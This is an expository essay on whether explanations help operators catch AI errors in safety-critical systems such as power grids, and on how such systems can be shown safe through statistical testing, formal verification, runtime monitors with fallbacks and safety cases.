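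Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods for explaining neural networks, and none met all three standards. Maps of a model's "attention", which show the parts of the input it weights most, met none. These judgements come from a position paper, and the four families did not include LIME or SHAP, but engineers can hold both methods to the same standards. If SHAP attributes an alarm to flow sensor 3, replacing that sensor's reading with a normal one should lower the detector's score. The sensor should still rank first when the engineers rerun SHAP with different random samples. If they conclude that the detector relies too heavily on that sensor, they should be able to predict that a small drift in its readings will cause a false alarm, then produce that alarm on a simulator.

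## Do explanations help operators catch the system's mistakes?

An explanation can pass every test on a simulator and still fail to prevent an accident, because someone in the control room has to use it. Suppose an advisory system recommends disconnecting a power line for maintenance. It relies on an old reading that puts a nearby transformer at 60% of its rated load, when the true figure is now 95%. The explanation on the screen includes the 60% figure. To prevent an overload, the operator has to:

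1. notice the explanation among everything else on the screens;
2. understand that the recommendation depends on the transformer's load;
3. judge that the recommendation is wrong, which requires knowing or checking the true load;
4. reject it before the switching goes ahead.

Any of these steps can fail. An operator dealing with an alarm elsewhere may not read the explanation. One who reads it may take the 60% for background information, or may understand its importance but have no reason to doubt the figure. An operator who does doubt it may need two minutes to check with the substation when the switching is one minute away. And if the explanation misstates what the model relied on, as post-hoc explanations sometimes do, it may not mention the transformer at all.

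The chance of catching an error this way is

P(catch) = P(notice) × P(understand) × P(judge wrong) × P(act in time)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each is 80%, the operator catches about 41% of errors. An explanation so clear that everyone understood it would raise this only to 51%. A display can also help with one step and hinder another. If extra detail raises understanding from 60% to 90% but lowers noticing from 80% to 50%, the product of the two falls from 48% to 45%.

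Operators also catch errors without an explanation, by looking at the readings themselves. An experiment on whether explanations help therefore has to compare people who get an explanation with people who don't.

### A clear model of apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four such experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same price from the model. Some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version of the model used two of the facts, and another used all eight.

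People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its prices no more closely than people who saw only the prices from the eight-fact model. On ordinary apartments, the model's estimates were better than theirs, so following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

The last apartment tested whether people would correct a mistake by the formula. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that few buyers would want. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the number that caused the error was on their screens. The second experiment, which used typical US prices, had the same result.

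The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a red notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the notice, people who saw the formula did worse again. With it, people corrected the price more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In terms of the four steps, the formula improved understanding but made the problem harder to notice.

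The formula did help the researchers, who had time to study it. They designed the trap after seeing the formula's large value for bathrooms, and they say this kind of analysis would have been harder with an opaque model. The participants were members of the public who were paid the same however accurate they were, so trained operators might have looked more carefully.

### Explanations that make people agree more

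Many earlier studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy. In one study, people identified fake reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with explained advice, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

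Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. More accurate participants earned more. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so participants couldn't earn the top bonuses there by copying it.

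Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommendation. LIME chose the highlights in some versions and a person chose them in others. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when LIME's highlights were added. No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

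The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy to see.

The AI's confidence was also an unusually good guide to its errors in this study. It was wrong on 7 of the 25 reviews it was least confident about and on 1 of the other 25. An explanation might add more if a model's confidence were a worse guide.

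Whether extra agreement does harm depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose advice is right with probability q, and an explanation makes people more likely to accept it by the same amount d whether it is right or wrong. If rejecting right advice costs 1 and accepting wrong advice costs K, the explanation does more harm than good when

(1 − q)·d·K > q·d, which means K > q/(1 − q)

The threshold is 5.25 for advice that is right 84% of the time and 99 for advice that is right 99% of the time. On a power grid, rejecting good advice might mean running a more expensive plant for an hour, while accepting bad advice might cause a blackout, so K could be well above 99.

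Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether explanations work. On the beer reviews, people who saw explanations written by a person and adapted to the AI's confidence were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the confidence, but more of them rated the AI's help as useful (70% compared with 57%).

### Errors in plain view

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students on a task closer to an operator's job. On each of 200 missions, the students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

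For half of the missions, the screen also showed how the aid had calculated each score and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the aid had missed a condition, the symbol for that condition was missing from the chart. If it had miscalculated a condition's effect, the chart showed the wrong number. A careful student could therefore find the error.

With this fuller display, students accepted right advice more often, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. But they didn't reject wrong advice any more often, so their accuracy improved only on missions where the aid was right. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which a fuller display made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

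People's expectations of an aid's reliability seem to affect whether a fuller display helps them catch its mistakes. In a 2023 experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable the aid would be. The fuller display helped people reject wrong advice from an aid they knew to be less reliable, but it did not eliminate their tendency to accept wrong advice from a more reliable one.

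This is a problem for critical systems, because a utility would install only a reliable aid. If an aid makes ten recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, an operator sees a wrong one about every 100 days. The students in the 2024 experiment saw a wrong recommendation once every four missions, and they learned after each mission whether the aid had been right.

### Nuclear operators and other professionals

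van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparent automation in safety-critical fields. Twelve used people from outside the profession, mostly students and local residents, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Overall, transparency tended to help people who responded to proposals or supervised automation, usually without increasing their workload. Two studies did report a higher workload.

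Nine of the studies measured situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Some found an improvement and others found no effect. The result can depend on how awareness is measured. One study found a benefit when researchers tested what people knew, but not when people rated their own awareness.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance, so better awareness does not guarantee better decisions.

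The review's most relevant evidence for power plants comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the screens showed what automatic controllers were doing beside the equipment they controlled, and also included more detailed displays and messages. Operators reported lower workload, responded faster to upsets and detected more deviations in the process. In the second experiment, spoken messages improved awareness when they described what had failed and why, but not when they described only what had failed.

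In the third experiment, one automated agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays listed its past, current and planned actions. With these displays, operators detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often, but their awareness and workload didn't change.

The results may differ for at least two reasons. A separate list of the agent's actions may have drawn attention away from the plant, whereas information beside a valve or pump kept attention on it. Operators in the third experiment also watched an agent run the plant instead of running it themselves. Because both the displays and the operators' job changed, comparing the three experiments can't show which mattered more.

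Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. Tatasciore and colleagues list this among the studies of experts that generally support transparency, but also cite it when advising caution about using transparency for urgent decisions.

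Results from students may not carry over to professionals, who could catch more mistakes or fewer. An experienced grid operator may know that a transformer is never at 60% on a winter evening, which a student wouldn't. But the operator may also have stopped checking the system's advice after months of good advice. Student experiments are most relevant to jobs in which a person accepts or rejects one recommendation at a time, and less relevant to supervising automation, which experts often do, as Tatasciore and colleagues note.

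### What to display, and how long there is to read it

Most of these displays gave reasons for a recommendation. A designer can also show the system's confidence, limits or intended next actions, and these help in different circumstances.

In the vehicle experiment, about half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). When it was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, so there was no net gain. Always choosing the other vehicle in those cases would have been right only 40% of the time.

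Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. The system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. A low confidence rating is therefore most useful when it means the advice is probably wrong, or when the operator has a better way to decide.

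The red notice in the apartment experiment warned people about the model's limits and made them look at the unusual feature, but it didn't explain the model's price. A similar notice for grid operators might warn that the current combination of wind and line outages is outside the system's operating domain. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual and added the notices themselves. A utility would need software to detect unusual cases, and if those cases were rare, most of the software's warnings could be false alarms.

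Showing the system's intended next actions gives an operator more time. If a display shows a switching action 60 seconds in advance, the operator has 60 seconds to complete the four steps. In the 2022 review, awareness improved when uncrewed aircraft displayed their past, current or planned flight paths. But in a study of a robot that already described what it saw and did, awareness didn't improve when the robot also said that it was turning to avoid a collision. The extra words may have added little that people couldn't work out themselves.

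Explanations also take time to read. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for the vehicle task. A fuller display improved accuracy, but not enough to offset the accuracy lost with the shorter time limit. In the studies covered by the 2022 review, nuclear operators responded faster when information was beside the equipment, but people choosing plans for several uncrewed vehicles took longer in one study and about the same time in another.

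A controller that acts many times a second is too fast for a person to approve each action, whatever the display shows. Operators can still use explanations to review its actions afterwards or to decide whether to leave it switched on.

### When the division of work changes

The operator's role determines what the system has to explain. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) describes three ways to divide work between people and AI in power grids, railways and air traffic control, each of which calls for different information.

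| Division of work | The person's task | What the person needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises and the person controls | Choose an action and carry it out | The options, with the effects and uncertainty of each |
| The person and AI both act | Coordinate with the AI | Who is doing what, when and how |
| AI controls | Direct automated functions and take over after a fault | The state of the system, the limits of the AI and what the person must take over |

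Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that the best way to divide work between the human and the AI depends on the situation and on the abilities of each. They also say that regulation sets requirements for human oversight.

The paper applies the framework to GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision tools in a transmission operator's control room. GridOptions predicts line overloads up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to prevent them. Operators see several different plans and their trade-offs, such as how secure each would keep the grid and how complicated it is. They choose a plan and carry it out themselves, so GridOptions belongs in the first row of the table.

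Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that people are less likely to rely on AI too much or too little when it gives evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation. This is plausible, because an operator can judge a plan more easily beside an alternative. But comparing plans wouldn't reveal an error they all share, such as an old reading that put the transformer at 60%.

Bansal and colleagues tested a similar idea by highlighting evidence for both possible answers. In a small pilot study, this seemed to make people less likely to follow wrong advice. In the main experiments, it did not make people significantly more accurate than showing them only the AI's confidence did.

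GridOptions still lacks several features that Leyli-abadi and colleagues want. It doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, let operators enter their own plan for comparison, or alert them when it recommends an action they haven't seen before. The last two features resemble the two changes that removed the clear model's disadvantage in the apartment experiments, where people either made their own estimate first or saw a notice about an unusual case. Both are therefore good candidates for a test with grid operators.

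If a later version shared control with the operator in real time, the operator might not have time to read a comparison of several plans. They would first need to know what the AI was about to do and which actions they still controlled.

### Is explanation the wrong tool, or were the displays poor?

One reading of these mixed results is that explanations are the wrong tool for catching mistakes. The apartment formula was simple and described the model exactly, yet people who saw it missed a large error more often. The students had the aid's mistakes in front of them but didn't catch more of those mistakes. Explanations written by a person didn't solve the problem in Bansal's study either. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which even a wrong explanation made listeners more likely to agree.

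If this interpretation is right, a utility should spend its money on automatic checks instead. Software that rejected readings with old timestamps would have caught the transformer error without requiring the operator to read anything.

The displays and training may instead have been at fault. A one-line notice removed the disadvantage of the apartment formula, and nuclear operators detected more deviations when information was beside the equipment. The students had only a short training session and 20 practice missions before using the aid, while professional operators have far more experience with their own systems.

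The apartment experiment supports this second reading only in part. Among people who got the notice, those who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't, so the benefit came from the notice. The nuclear experiments are stronger evidence because professionals detected more problems. However, the displays mostly showed what conventional automation was doing and why equipment had failed. They didn't explain how an opaque model had reached a recommendation, so the evidence is stronger for showing operators what automation is doing than for showing them why a model gave its advice.

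A utility could compare displays by planting wrong recommendations in simulator sessions and counting how many its operators catch in time, but this would take many operators. Suppose they catch 40% with the current display and would catch 60% with a new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the utility would need about 94 independent decisions on wrong recommendations for each display. With one planted error per operator, that means 94 operators per display, more than many control rooms employ.

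Planting ten errors in each session would require fewer people, although ten decisions by one operator are not fully independent. Operators would also soon learn to expect errors. The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues suggests that this would make explanations seem more useful on the simulator than they would be in a control room where the advice is almost always right.

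## Can an AI system be shown to be safe without being understood?

Operators often miss a system's mistakes even when the system displays its reasons, so a utility may prefer evidence of safety that doesn't depend on anyone following those reasons. People already rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is safe enough before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after an accident. If a manufacturer could demonstrate this for a neural network, the network's opacity might not matter.

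### The argument from reliability

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes philosophers who accept opaque systems even for high-risk decisions if the systems are accurate enough. Buijsman cites London, who argued this for medicine in 2019. Doctors often have no theory of why a treatment works, so London saw no reason to hold software to a higher standard. Choosing an explainable model over a more accurate one can leave patients undiagnosed or send them for unnecessary tests.

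London limited this argument to fields where people don't understand the underlying causes well. Power engineers understand the physics of current and voltage well, so they can check a switching command against it. They know much less about when a particular cable's insulation will fail, so the comparison with medicine is closer in that case.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends a more demanding view called computational reliabilism. On this view, people have good reason to believe an output if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. A high score alone doesn't establish reliability, so Durán also considers how experts developed and maintained the algorithm and whether a competent community accepts its results. He compares the algorithm to a microscope, which scientists trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know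 what they are looking at, and other scientists can reject a bad observation. But the laws of optics explain how a microscope works, and nobody has an equivalent theory for a large neural network.

Durán's main example is a face classifier. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to distinguish people who had criminal convictions or were wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. It scored about 95% on a common measure of accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to about 48%, which suggests the original network had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that this pattern still gives no reason to believe a particular person is a criminal, because facial features are not grounds for that conclusion. Examining the inside of the network would show which features it measured, but not whether they have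 anything to do with crime.

The example supports Durán's claim that transparency is not enough. It also shows that his alternative needs some understanding, because he rejects the classifier using knowledge about crime and faces that a test score could not have provided.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to a general requirement that AI be explicable. In his view, the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do. A bank should explain why it refused a loan, whether a person or a program made the decision, but people can use an accurate weather forecast without an explanation. The "catch" is that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. If those considerations are known, Robbins says, programmers can write them into ordinary software and don't need machine learning. He would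 therefore not use machine learning for any decision that requires an explanation. Under this approach, a power grid operator would use written rules to choose which district loses power in a shortage, but could still use a neural network to forecast demand.

This argument is too quick, because engineers can know which considerations matter without knowing how to combine them. They may agree that a fault detector should respond to the shape of the current wave and not to the date of the last inspection, yet be unable to write a rule that finds a power line lying on dry ground. An explanation could then show that a detector relies on the inspection date, even though no conventional program could replace that detector.

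Buijsman replies to the argument from reliability that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. He describes an experiment in which professional recruiters put in less effort and did worse with an AI system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. He concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, which they can sometimes do even if an opaque model helped them. This reply matters most when a person makes the decision. In a closed loop, the output goes straight to the grid, so the main problem is establishing that the output is reliable.

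A system's past success is good evidence only that it will work in similar conditions, and it can be hard to tell which differences matter to an opaque model. Buijsman mentions Tesla driving software that mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Testers might well have driven on many clear nights without thinking of the moon as a separate condition. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) argues more generally that interpretability is a precondition for a plausible assessment of reliability, because the assessment becomes less plausible as a model's assumptions become more complex.

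The dispute also affects policy. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) want regulators to make validation a central requirement, since testers can check outputs even when nobody can explain them. They warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and they leave open how well anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

### How long a failure-free test has to last

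Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of p per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than p, testers need a run so long that a controller with rate p would complete it without failing only 5% of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system |
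|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

One failure in a billion hours is roughly the limit for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They give a test time of about 115,000 years because they use a weaker standard than 95% confidence. If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for n hours without failing has a probability of

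n/(n + m)

of running for another m hours without failing. A billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years, therefore gives only an even chance of another billion. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

Simulation can shorten this. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the result then depends on what the simulators include. If they leave out the effect of ice on power lines, they will never show a failure caused by ice.

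Bloomfield and Rushby list other conditions for a valid test. Testers have to draw cases at random from the conditions of actual use, reproduce the system's surroundings accurately and judge every result correctly. Using the system haphazardly doesn't produce a random sample.

Suppose dangerous icing occurs in one hour out of 10,000, or about nine hours per decade, and a controller has a 50% chance of failing in each of those hours. Icing alone then gives it a failure rate of

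0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 per hour

or one failure in 20,000 hours. If it ran for 300,000 hours in ice-free weather without failing, testers who ignored the missing condition would claim a rate below one in 100,000 hours. The true rate would be at least five times higher. With icing in its natural proportion, the same test would include about 30 icy hours and would almost certainly reveal the problem.

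If the system fails once during the test, testers need about 4.7/p hours instead of 3/p to reach 95% confidence. But engineers will probably retrain the model after a failure. The retrained model may behave differently in other conditions too, so strictly speaking the test has to start again. Any later update raises the same problem.

### Where the rest of the confidence comes from

Aircraft makers can't test for 340,000 years either. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the makers first examine how a system was designed and built until they have good reason to believe it has few or no faults, and then test it for a feasible length of time.

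This prior confidence matters far more than the test hours. If engineers are justifiably 95% sure that the software has no faults, it has at least a 95% chance of never failing because of a fault. But if they know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the formula above gives it a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of running another 10n hours without failing.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that when engineers are already confident in a design, n hours without failure are enough to expect another 10n. An aircraft type may need a billion safe hours over its lifetime, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year, when few are flying. About 10,000 failure-free hours of testing would support that year, and completing it safely would help support the next.

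Engineers can't reach this confidence by examining a large neural network. If they were only 50% sure that it had no faults, the chance of ten more failure-free periods could be as low as about 60%. It is also hard to define a fault-free network. Every demand forecast is slightly wrong, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that AI components often have no specification to check them against.

The argument from reliability therefore works best when people can tolerate fairly frequent failures. To show that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 representative demands without a failure. A utility could do this for a program that sorts maintenance reports. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that valid statistical testing might be enough for such modest targets, but they say ordinary AI benchmarks don't meet the conditions for it.

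### Proving a limit without reading the network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a specified property. The proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that testers would never try.

A tiny network shows how this works. Its input x is how far the voltage is above its target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its output y is the size of the correction, which must never exceed 1.5. The network has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative number with zero:

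h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

The quickest method is to track the range of each number. As x goes from 0 to 1, h₁ stays between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so their difference must lie between −1 and 2. This doesn't prove that y stays below 1.5, because the upper limit of 2 combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, which can't occur together since both depend on the same x.

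Splitting the problem into cases gives a better answer. If x is at most 0.5, h₂ is zero, so y = 2x, which is at most 1. If x is above 0.5, y = 2x − (2x − 1) = 1. The correction therefore never exceeds 1, so the network satisfies the limit, and proving this doesn't require knowing why training produced these numbers.

Each neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check one at a time. In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that splits a neuron into cases only when necessary. They tried it on 45 networks of 300 neurons each, from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property required a network not to report that the aircraft was clear of conflict when another was directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved many of the properties, found inputs that violated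 others, and ran out of time on some.

Verification tools have improved since then, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. But in the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby still found that robustness had been guaranteed only for relatively simple systems, not for a self-driving car's object detector. Some grid controllers are closer in size to the aircraft networks. For example, the neural teacher in the 14-substation study had 512 neurons in its hidden layers.

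A proof covers only the property that someone specified. A controller that always outputs zero satisfies the rule "never correct by more than 1.5", but would let the voltage drift out of bounds. Engineers would need a second property that requires a large enough correction, and they have to understand the process to know how large.

The right property for an image model may be impossible to write down. Engineers can specify that changing a few pixels must not change the answer, but they can't write a formula that covers every possible picture of a cracked insulator. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people want accurate perception from such a model, not robustness. A model is robust but wrong if it labels a cracked insulator healthy and keeps that label after every small change to the image.

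### Proving that a disturbance dies out

Control engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a controlled process will settle, because limits on single outputs don't prove this. The function is a quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target and falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still.

In the simple model of stability, a deviation x grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step unless a controller corrects it. If the correction is u, the next deviation is

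x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) − u(t)

and a suitable Lyapunov function is V = x². Suppose a neural network chooses u, and its correction is always between 0.2 and 2.0 times the deviation. The next deviation then lies between 0.9x and −0.9x, so V falls to at most 81% of its previous value at every step. The voltage must return to its target, whatever the network chooses within that band.

Engineers can work out the band from the physics of the process, then use a verification tool to check that the network never leaves it. They can do this without understanding the network, as long as they are right about the process. If a storm takes out several lines and the growth factor rises to 1.3, a correction of 0.2x leaves 1.1x, and the deviation grows. The network still satisfies the proven property, but that property no longer guarantees stability. A delay in the readings, which the equation leaves out, could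 also invalidate the proof.

### A monitor and a simple fallback

Engineers don't have to prove anything about the network if they check its behaviour during operation. A runtime monitor needs to test only the situations that occur. A widely used arrangement called Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can fully verify, and a monitor that switches to the simple one when necessary.

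The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Take the same process, with a growth factor of 1.1. Suppose the deviation must never reach 10, and the equipment can correct it by at most 0.5 at each step. With the strongest possible correction, a deviation of x becomes

1.1x − 0.5

which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. At 6, for example, the next deviation would be 6.1, then 6.21, and no controller could stop it from growing. A monitor that waited until the deviation was close to 10 would therefore act far too late.

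It has to switch even before 5, because the AI might push the voltage in the wrong direction before the monitor can respond. To keep the next deviation below 5 after one such step,

1.1x + 0.5 < 5, so x < 4.09

The fallback therefore has to take control at about 4.1. The guarantee then doesn't depend on the AI at all, but the AI can use only about 41% of the permitted range.

The fallback can be a single rule that applies the strongest available correction until the deviation is small. The monitor needs only a threshold and a reliable reading. Inspection is most useful for the fallback and the monitor because both are interpretable, while the main controller can stay opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this general approach, in which conventional components guard AI that nobody can fully assess.

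Google described safeguards of this kind in 2018, when it let AI control the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system chose the actions predicted to save the most energy within its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked these actions again before carrying them out, and operators could take over at any time. Google also gave up some possible savings for safety by keeping the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used. The company still reported average energy savings of about 30%.

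A fallback that takes over too often can cause problems. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor is expensive and disruptive, so nuclear plants usually have intermediate protection. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a normal control system, a second system that steers the plant back into a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system as the last resort. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety, while the other two make a shutdown less likely to be needed.

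A voltage limit is easy to monitor because a conventional sensor can measure voltage. A boundary for an inspection drone is also easy to monitor, since ordinary navigation equipment can detect when the drone gets too close. But no simple device can check whether the drone's image model has missed a crack, because the device would have to recognise cracks too.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona detected a pedestrian walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and because the classification kept changing, it never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that checked the car's planned route against the same faulty classifications would have missed the danger too.

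Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers can sometimes change the system's task instead. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track, for example, doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic. Similarly, a utility could limit an AI controller to equipment whose state ordinary sensors can measure.

### When the monitor and the AI fail together

Adding a monitor seems to multiply safety. If the AI fails on one demand in 1,000 and the monitor also fails on one in 1,000, both should fail together on only one in a million. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, the result is

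P(both fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, which is 100 times worse. Almost all of this comes from the shared cause, so adding a third channel with the same weakness would barely help. Reducing the shared portion from 10% to 1% would lower the combined failure rate to about one in 91,000.

Some shared causes are easy to find, such as a voltage sensor or power supply that both channels use. Others are less obvious, such as when two neural networks from different companies may have learned from the same ten years of weather records, none of which include an ice storm.

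Two channels can even fail together without sharing any equipment, data or designers. Suppose 1% of situations are difficult, and each channel fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each channel has an overall failure rate of

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. Even if their failures are independent within the difficult situations, both fail on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of all demands, which is again one in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that some situations are simply hard for any system to interpret. They give the example of a human-driven car in San Francisco that threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, and they doubt that any test set would have included such an event.

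It is hard to settle the matter by testing both channels together, because showing that they fail together on no more than one demand in a million would take about 3 million demands without a joint failure. Engineers use two channels partly to avoid tests that large. Instead, they have to look for shared causes of failure by studying the sensors, the data, the software and the situations in which each channel is likely to fail. Those situations are much harder to identify for the AI channel because it is opaque.

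A second channel can still be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but that it is hard to show how much more reliable in a particular case. They therefore use AI monitors to reduce the number of emergencies and rely on a conventional backup for the final guarantee.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, in which engineers make a claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence and reasoning for each.

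For the voltage controller, the main claim might be that the deviation never reaches 10 within the operating domain. The smaller claims could include these:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor switches control before the deviation reaches 5 | A proof for the monitor's short program, and timing tests on the real hardware |
| The fallback reverses any deviation below 5 | A Lyapunov proof, and measurements of the growth factor and the equipment's strength |
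| No single fault disables both the monitor's reading and the fallback | An inspection of the sensors, wiring and power supplies |
| The AI triggers the fallback less than once a month on average | About three months of representative operation without a switch |

None of these claims requires knowing how the neural network produces its corrections. Only the last claim relies on a long run of trouble-free operation, and a modest failure rate is acceptable there. A safety case can therefore support an opaque AI component, provided the whole system's safety doesn't depend on that component.

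But the safety case still depends on people who understand the process. Someone has to decide that the deviation is the right quantity to limit, measure the growth factor, and notice that a storm could change it. A reviewer who asks what happens at a factor of 1.3 may find a flaw that none of the proofs in the table would have revealed. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to challenge safety cases in this way, and they also say that no method of finding hazards is perfect.

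The argument is much harder to make when safety depends directly on the AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases rely on detailed specifications and predictable components, whereas developers discover many abilities of large AI models only after training. If a utility rents a language model from another company, that company may update it without notice, leaving the utility with evidence about a model it no longer uses. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) notes a gap between how developers build AI and the methods that conventional safety standards recommend. It advises using AI only in environments and contexts where engineers have validated it.

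Engineers can also check parts of a safety case during operation. Bloomfield and Rushby call such checks safety performance indicators. One indicator might be how often a self-driving car comes within a metre of a pedestrian, or how often the voltage controller's deviation exceeds 3. These events should be much more common than real failures, so a rise in their number can reveal a problem long before an accident happens.

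### Finding out what went wrong

Even a strong safety case can contain a mistake, so engineers also need a way to learn from failures. In commercial aviation, investigators examine accidents and less serious incidents, and regulators can require repairs or ground a whole fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and correcting faults significantly improves long-term safety, even if repairs are sometimes imperfect.

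Engineers have to find the cause of a failure to repair the system, but in a Simplex design they can often do this without examining the inside of the neural network. They may see from the event log that the monitor switched too late because its sensor was slow, or that the fallback was too weak after a line went out of service. They can then correct the threshold or the equipment and repeat the proof.

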